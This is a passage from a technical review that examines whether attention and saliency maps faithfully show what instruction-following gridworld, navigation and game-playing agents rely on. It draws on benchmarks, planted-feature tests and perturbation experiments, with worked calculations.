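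The agent averages the maps with these weights, multiplies each cell's vector by that cell's value in the averaged map, and passes the products through a recurrent network. It then combines the network's output with a separate encoding of the instruction before choosing an action. Because the instruction can influence the action without passing through the maps, this design gives less reason to trust them than Spilsbury and Ilin's does.

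Rauso and colleagues score a word map against the n visible objects that match the word. An object counts as found if its cell has a weight of at least 0.5/n, so the threshold for "red" is half of the weight when one red object is visible and a quarter when two are. Accuracy is the share of matching objects found, and they compute it only at steps when at least one is visible.

For colour words, accuracy was between 70% and 80% and changed little as the researchers added objects. The maps for object words were worse at marking the exact cell and often marked the cell one step further from the agent. For "go to the green box", the map for "green" was bright on the box, while the map for "box" was bright on the cell behind it. When the researchers accepted any cell next to the object, accuracy ranged from over 90% down to about 80%. Accepting only the correct cell or the one behind it gave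 nearly the same result.

This shift is a real example of a map marking a neighbouring cell. It probably arises because the convolutional network includes information about the box in that cell's vector. If so, the map shows which vector the agent used, and the exact score penalizes it for being faithful. But the more generous scores are also easier to achieve by chance. A map that put all its weight on one random cell would hit the exact cell 2% of the time and the area around it up to 18% of the time. Rauso and colleagues also introduced the shifted measure after noticing the shift, so it's less convincing than a measure chosen in advance.

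The evaluation lacks a word-blind baseline, such as a map that ignores its word and divides its weight evenly between all visible objects. If one of four visible objects is red, this map gives it 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5 for a single match, so the object counts as missed. If two of the four are red, each still gets 0.25, but that is exactly the threshold for two matches, so the map scores 100%. It scores 100% whenever at least half of the visible objects match the word, which must happen often when the agent stands close to its target with little else in view. The published accuracies are almost certainly higher than this map would achieve in crowded scenes, but it isn't clear by how much.

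Rauso and colleagues compared the agent with a network that had no attention. In the hardest rooms, the agent succeeded about 90% of the time, and the network without attention did considerably worse. As with FollowNet, better performance doesn't show that the maps are correct.

A follow-up paper, *Integrating Text-Visual and Task Attention for Language-Guided Robot Learning* (Rauso, Caccavale and colleagues, 2024), extended the agent to instructions such as "pick up the red box and go to the green box". An extra module lowers the weights of words whose part of the task is complete. The weights for "pick up the red box" fall to zero once the agent has the box, but the researchers trained the module to produce this change by comparing its output with the correct mask, and it receives a signal from the environment indicating which parts are complete. The agent succeeded in more than 90% of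 episodes with the module, compared with about 70% without it. The paper gives no new accuracy for the word maps.

### Masks for rendered pictures

CLEVR-XAI applies the same idea to pictures. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each with three to ten simple solid objects on a grey surface, and recorded which pixels belong to each object. 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", have exactly one relevant object. The network they tested answered 98.2% of these correctly. It has no attention layer, and its heat maps are saliency maps computed after training.

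Their main score, mass accuracy, is the share of a map's total value that lies inside the target's outline, which is the same as precision in soft F1. A second score, rank accuracy, counts how many of the map's N brightest pixels lie on the target, where N is the number of pixels in the target. They also score each map against an outline of all the objects, which shows how much of the map falls on the background. The table gives the averages for five of the methods on questions the network answered correctly.

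| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

All five methods explain the same network's answers to the same questions, so the differences in their scores come from the methods. A low score in a gridworld might likewise reflect the method used to produce the map, even if the agent used the right object. The best method here, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed. It put 0.96 of its total on objects and 0.85 on the target, so its maps depend on the question and not just on where the objects are. Integrated gradients separates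 objects from background equally well but is worse at separating the target from other objects.

Small choices can matter as much as the method. Integrated gradients compares the picture with a blank one, and its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the blank was black. Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method by its score on this same benchmark, so a user without the right answers should expect less accurate maps. Target size also matters. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82.

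Arras and colleagues also tried to justify scoring the network's maps against the target. A network can only work out an object's colour from the object itself, because the colours are random and the background carries no information. If it answers colour questions correctly, it must have used the target. Restricting the test to these questions raised the scores of the three best methods by at most about 0.02. The researchers inferred from this that the network also relied mainly on the target for other questions.

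The first part of this argument is convincing and brings the task ground truth close to the model ground truth. The second part is weaker, because scores could be similar even if the model made some use of other evidence. For example, the researchers mention that shadows, which the outlines leave out, might reveal an object's shape. In a gridworld with random layouts, an agent that finds the goal must likewise have used information from the goal's cell, though perhaps at an earlier step or through a neighbouring cell's vector.

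Other tests of the same methods gave different results. In earlier experiments that scrambled a network's weights or training labels, maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed as they should, but those from guided backpropagation did not. Arras and colleagues suspect that such tests depart too far from the network's normal operation. They may be right, but a map can also highlight the right object partly because of how the method treats edges or colours. When the network really uses the target, a faithful map must both match the target and be sensitive to what the network has learned.

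For complex questions, even the correct set of relevant objects is uncertain, so Arras and colleagues made several outlines for each of 100,000 such questions. The narrowest includes only objects that the question has to identify uniquely, such as the grey cube in "How many objects are left from the grey cube?". The widest that still depends on the question includes every object selected at any stage of working out the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.82 with the narrower outline and 0.91 with the wider one.

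Relative words in gridworld instructions can make it unclear which objects should count when scoring a map. For "walk to the small yellow circle", a map might put 0.6 of its weight on the small yellow circle and 0.4 on the large one. It would score 0.6 if only the target counted and 1 if both circles did. Counting both seems fairer to an agent that compares their sizes, but it would also give a score of 1 to the map of an agent that ignored the word "small" and attended only to the yellow circles.

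## Comparing attention with a fully known computation

Comparing an attention map with the target's cell does not show what the network computed. Researchers can work out a very small network's computation from its learned weights. For a larger network, they can arrange the training data so that only one feature leads to success, or build a network whose computation they chose themselves.

### Finding a cell from two words

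In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) derived the computation a network uses to find an object on a grid. They began with ReaSCAN, a successor to gSCAN with longer commands. When they added the target's location to the command, their agent got 99.9% of action sequences right in all seven held-out tests, so finding the target was the hard part, rather than walking to it. Attention maps had left this unclear, because in gSCAN's test on red squares the original agent attended most to the correct target in half of the cases it got wrong, as Sikarwar and colleagues point out.

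Their simpler task, RefEx, leaves out the walking. The network receives two words, such as "red cylinder", and a six-by-six grid, and has to pick the one cell that matches. There are three colours and three shapes. The network is a transformer reduced to a single attention layer with a single head. Each of its 38 tokens (two words and 36 cells) enters as a list of 12 zeros and ones. A red cylinder's cell has a one for its colour and a one for its shape, but in different positions from those used for the words "red" and "cylinder", so the network has to learn which word goes with which attribute. An empty cell has only zeros.

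This network found the right cell in 100% of ordinary test cases. It did equally well on red circles, which never appeared in training, and on green squares, which appeared in training only as distractors. A version with the extra words "small" and "big" also scored 100% in every test. Commands that relate two objects, for example by saying they are the same size, required a second layer.

At first the network did worse on green squares than on red circles, although red circles should have been harder. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that it had learned that a green square is never the target. They cut the average number of green distractor squares in the training data by about 75% and retrained the network, and its score on green squares rose to 100%.

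### From attention weights to an answer

For each cell i, the network computes a score for every token j and turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ with the softmax function. It averages the tokens' vectors vⱼ with these weights, multiplies the average by a learned matrix W and adds the cell's own list of numbers xᵢ:

rᵢ = xᵢ + W(αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ)

Here n is 38. The cell's logit Lᵢ is the sum of the 12 numbers in rᵢ, and the network picks the cell with the highest logit. For a cell with an object in it, the numbers in xᵢ add up to 2. If sⱼ stands for the sum of the numbers in Wvⱼ, then

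Lᵢ = 2 + αᵢ₁s₁ + αᵢ₂s₂ + … + αᵢₙsₙ

Most of these terms hardly matter. Sikarwar and colleagues found that when j is a cell, either the weight or sⱼ is very small, which leaves only the command words:

Lᵢ ≈ 2 + Σ αᵢⱼsⱼ, summed over the command words j

Each word that matches one of the cell's attributes adds a large amount to this sum, and other words add little. For "red cylinder", the cell containing the red cylinder is a full match, with two large terms. A cell containing a red circle or a blue cylinder is a partial match, with one large term, and a cell containing a green square has none.

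Two of the objections to attention in text classifiers don't apply here. No encoder mixes the tokens before the attention layer, so each vector corresponds to exactly one word or cell. And the number sⱼ measures how much a token's vector changes the answer, which a heat map doesn't show.

To test this account, Sikarwar and colleagues wrote a table of scores by hand, with 1 wherever a cell matches a word and 0 everywhere else. They set s to 12 for every word and 0 for every cell. This hand-built network also answered every test correctly, and they say it describes essentially everything the trained network does.

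The perfect score shows that the procedure is enough to solve the task. The evidence that the trained network follows this procedure is only a rough similarity between the two tables of scores. In the trained network, s ranges from 216 to 347 for the six words, and the scores for mismatches go as low as −9.07.

### A right answer with misleading word maps

The formula can be used to check whether a word map drawn from raw weights points to the object the network chooses. In an invented example, the command is "red cylinder". A matching word has a score of about 3.58, so its exponential is about 36. Every other token has a score of 0, so its exponential is 1. The value of s is 10 for the words and 0 for the cells.

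At the red cylinder's cell, both words match. The exponentials sum to 36 + 36 + 36 = 108, so each word gets a weight of 36/108, or 0.33, and the logit is 2 + 10 × 72/108, or 8.7. At the red circle's cell, only "red" matches. The sum is 36 + 37 = 73, so the weight on "red" is 36/73, or 0.49.

| Cell | Weight on "red" | Weight on "cylinder" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 0.33 | 0.33 | 8.7 |
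| Red circle | 0.49 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| Blue cylinder | 0.01 | 0.49 | 7.1 |
| Green square | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.5 |

The network chooses correctly, but the map for "red" is brightest on the red circle and the map for "cylinder" is brightest on the blue cylinder. The weights at each cell must sum to one, so when both words match the object in a cell, they split the weight.

The same thing happens in the trained network. The appendix of the RefEx paper lists all the network's scores and values of s, which is enough to calculate the maps for any scene. Transformers normally divide their scores by the square root of the vector length, here √12, before applying softmax. With that division, the listed numbers give the following results for a grid with a red cylinder, a red circle, a blue cylinder and 33 empty cells.

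| Cell | Weight on "red" | Weight on "cylinder" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 0.09 | 0.17 | 71 |
| Red circle | 0.13 | 0.03 | 52 |
| Blue cylinder | 0.00 | 0.19 | 49 |

Both word maps are again brightest on the wrong object. For "cylinder", the cause is the same as in the invented example, since the two cylinders have almost the same score for that word (7.54 and 7.51). For "red", most of the difference in brightness comes from the scores, which are 5.29 for the red cylinder and 6.27 for the red circle.

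The formula in the paper leaves out the division by √12. Without it, the network would choose the red circle in this scene, with a logit of 252 against 237. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 100%, so the trained network probably did divide its scores. The conclusion about the maps is the same either way. Without the division, the weight on "red" would be 0.82 for the red circle and 0.09 for the red cylinder.

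The effect doesn't occur for every command. Suppose the command is "green circle" and the grid holds a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. The weight on "green" is 0.20 at the green circle and 0.10 at the green square, because the network happened to learn a much higher score for green circles.

These word maps are faithful, because each weight multiplied by s is exactly what the word adds to the cell's logit, and "red" adds more at the red circle. But the brightest cell in a single word's map is not necessarily the network's choice. Adding the two maps puts the red cylinder first in both tables.

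Another way to misread this network is to draw the map in the opposite direction, from the word "red" to the cells, as many word maps do. Those weights have no effect on the answer, because the network calculates its logits only from what the cells attend to. They are also nearly even in the trained network. The scores from "red" to the different kinds of object all lie between −0.21 and 0.39, and the green circle has the highest.

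Sikarwar and colleagues report that s was negative for the command words in some training runs. In those runs, the correct cell is the one with the least weight on those words, so a heat map would be dark where one from a run with positive s would be bright, even though both networks pick the same cell.

In the version with sizes, a cell's score depends only on the word and the cell's own contents, so it can't reflect how an object's size compares with others'. The network learned a score for "small" that falls with absolute size. For red circles of sizes 1 to 4, the scores are 5.67, 0.40, −1.87 and −8.04. The network compares objects later, through the cells' logits. If the smallest red circle in a scene is size 3, a map for "small" may not highlight it, even though the network picks it correctly.

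### Keeping track of position along a row

Researchers can also compare attention with an algorithm proven to solve the task. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) used a gridworld made of a single row of cells with a wall at each end. The network receives a list of left and right moves and has to give the agent's position after each one. The moves are far simpler than sentences, but the network still has to work out where a series of commands leads.

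Without walls, the agent's position would be its starting cell plus the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. With walls, this count can be wrong because a move into a wall does nothing. Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a four-cell row, then moves right four times and left once. The count puts it in cell 4, but the wall blocked the fourth move, so it is in cell 3. To get the right position, one can find the last time the agent was at a wall and count only the moves since then. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this for a row of any length and any number of moves.

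They then trained transformers on such tasks and plotted the attention weights of some successful ones. In the gridworld, a head in the first layer spread its weight evenly over all earlier moves, which is useful for counting. Two heads in the fourth layer attended to moments when the agent was at a wall, one for the left wall and one for the right.

According to the paper's caption, this agrees with the theoretical construction, but the main text calls the comparison preliminary and doesn't claim that trained networks work the same way as the proofs. This caution is appropriate. The construction needs only two layers, while the wall-finding heads were in the fourth, so the trained network can't be an exact copy. The maps show that the network picked out the information this algorithm needs, but another algorithm might need the same information. Unlike in RefEx, where the account of the computation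 came from the network's own weights, the account here came from a proof about what some network could do.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence on a related task, deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Their construction counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd or even. A network that worked this way should fail on counts that were rare in training, and the trained network's accuracy did fall on those counts. This is a stronger test than visual resemblance because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

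### Planting the feature a network must use

Few networks are small enough to analyse in these ways. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) instead changed the data so that a network could succeed only by using one known feature. They trained the network until it succeeded, then checked whether the map highlighted that feature.

Adding a useful feature to the data isn't enough, since a network may ignore it. In an earlier dataset, dogs and birds always had different backgrounds, and Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animals alone or from the backgrounds alone. So they first destroy the old connection between inputs and labels. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which limits any network that ignores the planted feature to an expected accuracy of

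max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so no network can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy. The researchers then add a feature that depends on the new label.

Attention was one of the methods they tested. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, then replaced every article with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier had a recurrent encoder and an attention layer, much like the ones in the 2019 dispute. Because the labels were random, it must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of more than 97%. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

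In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, randomly changed either all to "a" or all to "the". Zhou and colleagues trained on each version 11 times and got more than 97% accuracy every time. The table gives the average share of attention, with the share of words in brackets.

| Version | Informative articles | Decoy articles | Other words |
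|---|---|---|---|
| All articles informative | 10.3% (7.9%) | none | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| First half informative | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half informative | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

When the second half was informative, the decoys got slightly more attention on average than the articles that decided the answer. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points when the first half was informative. In one of those runs, the map was nearly perfect and highlighted only the informative articles. Anyone who had trained the network only once and seen that map would have greatly overestimated how faithful attention is.

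Zhou and colleagues expected close to 100% of the attention to fall on the informative articles. That standard is fair for a map over words, because the other words carried no information about the label. It's too strict for testing the attention layer itself, because the recurrent encoder can copy information about "the" into the vectors of the surrounding words. A review also contains several articles, and the network needs only one of them.

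Models in which one component selects some of the words and a second classifies the text from only those words did much better on the same data. When all the articles were informative, almost every trained model selected articles with near-perfect precision and recall. This supports the case for agents in which information can reach the action only through an attention map. But when there were decoys, the models often selected some of them too, so a forced selection can still include inputs that make no difference.

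Tests with planted features also show that saliency maps can do worse when the evidence is a feature's absence. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers on photographs of similar birds, again with random labels, and altered the photographs of one class, for example by adding a watermark. About 70% of the classifiers reached more than 95% accuracy. None of the five kinds of saliency map reliably put nearly all its weight on the altered region. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by comparing many versions of the picture with different regions hidden. It put 69% of its weight on the altered region on average when that region covered 40% of the picture. The maps were often worse when the watermark was missing, although its absence identifies the other class just as well.

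One recommended check, before anyone relies on a map, is a "dry run" in which developers train networks that must use a known feature and test whether the method finds it. A gridworld would suit this well. Suppose every room has two red balls and the command is always "go to the red ball". The experimenter picks one ball at random as the goal and places a grey key beside it. An agent that regularly goes to the correct ball must be using the key. A map that marked only that ball would look right to a viewer but would omit the key, which determined the agent's choice.

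Even then, the experimenter would have to decide which cells count. An encoder might copy information about the key's presence into the ball's cell, and the agent could also find the ball with no key beside it and go to the other one. Zhou and colleagues address this by counting every place where the planted feature could have appeared, which here means the cells beside each ball.

### Networks built to follow a known program

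Another option is to start from the computation and make a network that carries it out. *Tracr* compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every attention head is known in advance. *InterpBench* provides semi-synthetic transformers, which are trained to follow a known circuit (a set of components that together do the task). *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), on gaps in how well interpretability methods recover mechanisms, cites both. Circuit tracing is a method for following a computation through a network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a 2025 replication of it on a simple mechanism that was already known.

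These resources are mostly for testing methods that search for circuits, and the comparison involves choices. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes this point in its title and cites MIB, a 2025 benchmark for such methods, and a 2024 paper arguing that the usual measures of a circuit's quality are not robust. An attention map from a compiled network could at least be checked against an undisputed answer.

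Compiled networks may also be tidier than trained ones, which can make attention maps look better on them. RefEx allows a direct comparison because it has a hand-built and a trained network for the same task. For the command "red cylinder", the hand-built network gives "red" a weight of about 0.035 at both the red cylinder and the red circle, if it also divides its scores by √12. The two cells would look the same on a heat map. In the trained network, the weights are 0.09 at the red cylinder and 0.13 at the red circle, so the wrong object looks brighter.

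## Testing maps by changing the input, the instruction or the attention

Most agents are too large for anyone to derive their computation from their parameters, and their training data contains no planted cue that they had to use. Researchers can still blur part of the scene, erase words from the instruction or overwrite the attention weights, and then record what the agent does. Only overwriting the attention weights tests the attention map directly. The other two changes show what the agent relied on, which researchers then have to compare with the map.

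### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a saliency map for agents that play Atari video games. These agents receive no instruction and choose each action from the current frame and a memory of earlier ones. To find out how much an agent relies on one spot, the researchers blur the frame around it, run the network again and compare the outputs:

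S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original frame, I′ is the same frame with one spot blurred, and π is the list of the network's outputs for the possible actions. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences. Repeating the calculation for spots across the frame gives a perturbation saliency map.

Suppose an agent moves left, moves right or stays still with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes these to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ball's saliency is ½ × (0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.16. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether the ball made moving left more or less likely.

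Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because covering the spot with a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to. Blurring a ball leaves it roughly in place and only makes the agent less certain of its position. But blurring an evenly coloured area changes nothing, so an empty corridor stays dark on the map even if its emptiness is the reason the agent walks down it.

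The map also depends on which output is compared. Greydanus and colleagues compared the scores fed into the softmax function rather than the resulting probabilities because the scores gave sharper maps, but a sharper map may be more plausible without being more faithful. With six possible actions, for example, a blur that raised every score by 1 would have a saliency of 3 but leave every probability unchanged.

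They also checked the method by training agents to predict the action a strong player would choose, with that action encoded in "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. Control agents received random hint pixels. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly differed between the two groups, although their play looked the same. This is decent evidence for the method, but it is weaker than the tests with random labels, where a network could not succeed without the planted feature. The control agents played well without useful hints, so the other agents could have done so too. Scrambling the other agents' hints and checking whether they played worse would have shown whether they relied on the hints.

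### When two maps agree

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, used these maps to check an Atari agent's attention. Their agent encodes each frame as a 27 by 20 grid and has four attention heads. The part of the network that chooses actions receives information about the frame only through the heads' weighted averages. Each head's query depends on the agent's memory from the previous step.

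Mott and colleagues let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then blurred the last frame at one point after another. They made one saliency map for the agent's choice of action and another for its estimate of future reward. In an example from Ms. Pacman, the action map matched a head that attended to the area around the player, and the reward map matched a different head that attended further along the paths through the maze. They report that saliency "corresponds well" with attention, but they base this on examples and give no score for the agreement.

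Agreement between two kinds of map is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every scene contains four objects, and each method marks the object the agent relied on in 70% of scenes. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three objects, both methods mark the right object in 49% of scenes and the same wrong object in 3%, so they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they agree in every scene but are still right in only 70%.

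Attention and saliency are closely linked in this agent, so some agreement between the two maps follows from the design. Blurring a location that has almost no attention weight can barely change the weighted average, unless the blur spreads to other locations' vectors or redirects the attention. The comparison is still useful because the maps would differ if the encoder had moved information a long way across the frame before the attention layer. Their agreement suggests that the vector at a location with high attention mostly describes what is near that location, at least in the examples.

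Mott and colleagues also report a more direct test in an appendix. They set every attention weight below a tenth of its map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and let the agent play four games. Its scores were broadly similar to before, which is better evidence than the matching maps.

The test mainly checks for omissions, meaning dark areas that the agent needed. It can't detect false attributions, meaning bright areas that made no difference, because all the bright areas kept their weight. The final score is also as coarse as a success rate.

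### Turning a heat map into a testable claim

Researchers usually want to conclude more from a map than which pixels matter. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers on agents trained by reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence, for a total of 46 claims. All 46 claims treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also used this to explain its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence, and none of the nine claims about attention maps did.

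Some of the claims were too vague to test. One said that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing claims in a fixed form that states which things are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change those things in the game and check whether the saliency and the behaviour change as predicted.

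They made these changes in ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. Moving a wall of bricks this way produces a frame that the game itself could draw, whereas a blur produces one that it never would. They then computed three kinds of saliency map for the same altered states:

- Jacobian maps use the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel.
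- Perturbation maps use Greydanus and colleagues' blur.
- Object maps cover one object at a time with the background colour and record how the agent's estimates of future reward change.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and the saliency maps were bright there, so the agent seemed to have learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it dimmed when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern.

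This counts against the claim about tunnels, but not necessarily against the map. An agent that had learned to aim at one particular part of the wall would produce the same results, and a faithful map of that agent should change when the tunnel moves. The mistake would be to infer that the agent recognises tunnels because this area matters to it.

The next claim concerned the maze game Amidar, where saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. This suggested that the agent might be using the score to track where it was in its usual route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, set it to random numbers or reset it to zero every few steps. All four changes altered the agent's total reward over time, and the agent played clearly worse when the score jumped about, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four changes, the correlation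 between changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one correlation was statistically significant.

Changing the score did change how the agent played, so the map was right in that respect. But the map did little to show how the agent used the score or when changing it would do harm.

The third claim was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter in the videos when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, with no significant effect.

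Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. A map can lead researchers to suspect that the score matters in Amidar, which few people would have guessed, but they need an experiment to find out whether and how it does. The case studies didn't include attention maps, so the results aren't direct evidence about attention weights. But the advice applies to attention maps too, because the errors came largely from how people interpreted the bright areas.

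### Erasing words from navigation instructions

With an instruction-following agent, researchers can also change the instruction. Serrano and Smith removed the most attended items from text classifiers, but the same test is harder to apply to an agent that remembers earlier steps. If the instruction begins with going to the living room and a researcher erases "living" at the second step, the action may not change, because the agent read the word at the first step and still has it in memory.

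Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, solved this by erasing the words from the start. To test a map over the words at step t, they erase its top words, return the agent to its starting point and force it to repeat its original actions up to step t. The agent therefore sees the same views as before, but it has never read the erased words. They measure how far the probability of the original action p falls:

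drop after erasing = p(full instruction) − p(instruction without the top words)

drop after keeping = p(full instruction) − p(top words only)

If a ranking is faithful, removing its top words should cause a large drop, and keeping only those words should cause a small one. The researchers also count how often the agent's choice changes in each case.

The researchers tested a transformer agent and a recurrent-network agent in photographed buildings. The instructions in the R2R dataset average 30 words, and the researchers either erased four words from each or kept only four. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in buildings the agents had not seen in training.

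| Method of ranking words | Transformer, top words erased | Transformer, only top words kept | Recurrent, top words erased | Recurrent, only top words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 28.7 | 47.0 | 21.3 | 49.8 |
| Attention weights × vector length | 29.4 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 46.0 |
| Gradient | 36.3 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 47.7 |
| Gradient × input | 35.4 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
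| Integrated gradients | 48.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 | 35.8 |

Attention weights ranked last in every column. Accounting for vector length noticeably improved the recurrent agent's maps but barely improved the transformer's. On a second dataset with longer instructions, the researchers erased about 25 words. Erasing the words ranked highest by attention changed 47.2% of the transformer's decisions, while erasing those ranked highest by integrated gradients changed 73.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention maps do not faithfully explain either agent.

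The ranking of the methods is convincing, but the conclusion about attention needs two qualifications. The benchmark doesn't include randomly chosen words as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance attention is. The test also measures a word's total effect since the start of the episode, while the attention weights at step t describe only what the agent reads at that step. If the agent used "living room" at the first step and then relied on memory, a low weight on those words at the second step would be accurate, but the test would count it as an error. Gradients avoid this penalty if the calculation also runs back through the agent's memory.

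Chen and colleagues also tested the words that people had marked as the reasons for each move. Erasing these words changed 36.7% of the transformer's decisions, while erasing the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1%. For the recurrent agent, the figures were 28.3% and 50.2%. These agents evidently don't depend most on the words a person would use, so a word map that matched human judgement would be partly wrong about what the agents depend on.

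Zhu and colleagues masked either all the nouns or all the direction words, such as "left" and "stop", in the instructions given to nine navigation agents. As a control, they masked equally many random words. The table shows how much the success rate fell relative to unmasked instructions, as a range over the agents.

| Masked words | Six indoor agents | Three outdoor agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 20–48% | 6–36% |
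| As many random words | 8–35% | 15–55% |
| Direction words | 11–39% | 45–90% |
| As many random words | 3–14% | 8–23% |

All the indoor agents performed worse when nouns were masked than when random words were masked. The outdoor agents, which navigate through street photographs, performed worse when random words were masked. Zhu and colleagues suspect that weak image features prevent the outdoor agents from making use of objects. The result may also be partly due to random masking removing some direction words, which these agents depend on heavily.

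The masking results are a rough check on word maps. If an outdoor agent's attention fell mostly on nouns, its maps would be hard to reconcile with those results. But success rates can't test the map at a particular step.

The experiments also suggest that matching words to objects can matter less than one would expect. Masking the named objects in the pictures lowered the indoor agents' success by 5% to 24%, and masking the nouns in the instructions hurt every one of these agents more. Zhu and colleagues describe this as unbalanced attention on text and vision, but by "attention" they mean dependence, since they measured no attention weights here.

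### Does attention follow the scene, or does the action follow attention?

An attention map can change with the scene without affecting the action. *Robust and Interpretable Grounding of Spatial References with Relation Networks* (Yang, Lan and Narasimhan, 2020) reports a clear case of attention that depends on the scene. The agent moves through Puddle World, a gridworld with puddles to avoid, and follows instructions such as "Reach cell that is rock one below spade".

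The network scores pairs of neighbouring cells for how well they help locate the goal. For each pair, it weights the words of the instruction:

α(k) ∝ exp(hₖ · [cᵢ, cⱼ])

Here hₖ is the vector of word k, and [cᵢ, cⱼ] joins the vectors of the two cells. The network uses the weighted average of the word vectors to set the parameters of the small network that scores the pair.

Yang and colleagues compare the weights for two rocks in the same scene. The weights on "rock" and "spade" are both high for the rock below the spade, but not for a rock elsewhere. The researchers say this demonstrates correct grounding of both objects. The comparison does show that the network links the words to what is in the cells. But the formula makes such a difference likely whenever the word "spade" has a vector similar to that of a spade in the scene, and the comparison doesn't show that the difference affects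 where the agent goes.

The small network also receives the contents of both cells, so it could tell the rocks apart without the difference in attention. One could test this by swapping the word weights of the two pairs and keeping the scene the same. If the scores did not change, the difference in attention would not determine which rock is picked.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent by adding up to ten unfamiliar objects to the scene. Its error in reaching the goal rose by about 30%, compared with more than 45% for a convolutional network. This is useful evidence that the agent as a whole is robust, but it isn't evidence about the attention weights.

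Mott and colleagues wanted to show that attention influences actions rather than just accompanying them. They inserted a picture of an enemy fish into the game Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish was only an image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

In an ordinary agent, the fish could have caused the attention and the shot separately. It is safer to infer here that attention to the fish caused the shot, because this agent receives visual information only through its attention heads. But to show this, the researchers would have had to leave the fish in the picture and remove the attention from it.

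### Crossing a word with a cell

A word map is meant to show a link between a word and a place. If the map for "red" is bright on the red ball, the word should matter because of what is in that cell. A researcher can test this by comparing all four combinations of keeping or deleting the word and showing or masking the cell, since neither change alone can test the link.

Suppose a room has a red ball and a blue ball in different directions from the agent, and the instruction is "go to the red ball". The right action is the first step towards the red ball. Masking a cell means replacing its contents with empty floor. The probabilities of the right action below are invented but plausible.

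| Instruction | Red ball visible | Red ball's cell masked |
|---|---|---|
| "go to the red ball" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "go to the ball" | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without "red", the agent has to guess between the two balls. Without the red ball, it mostly heads for the blue one, whatever the instruction. The interaction is

0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

Deleting the word lowers the value by 0.4 when the red ball is visible and has no effect when it is masked. All of the word's effect therefore depends on that cell. If the four numbers had been 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, in the same order as in the formula, deleting the word would have lowered the value by 0.4 whether or not the ball was masked. The interaction would then be zero, even though both the word and the cell mattered.

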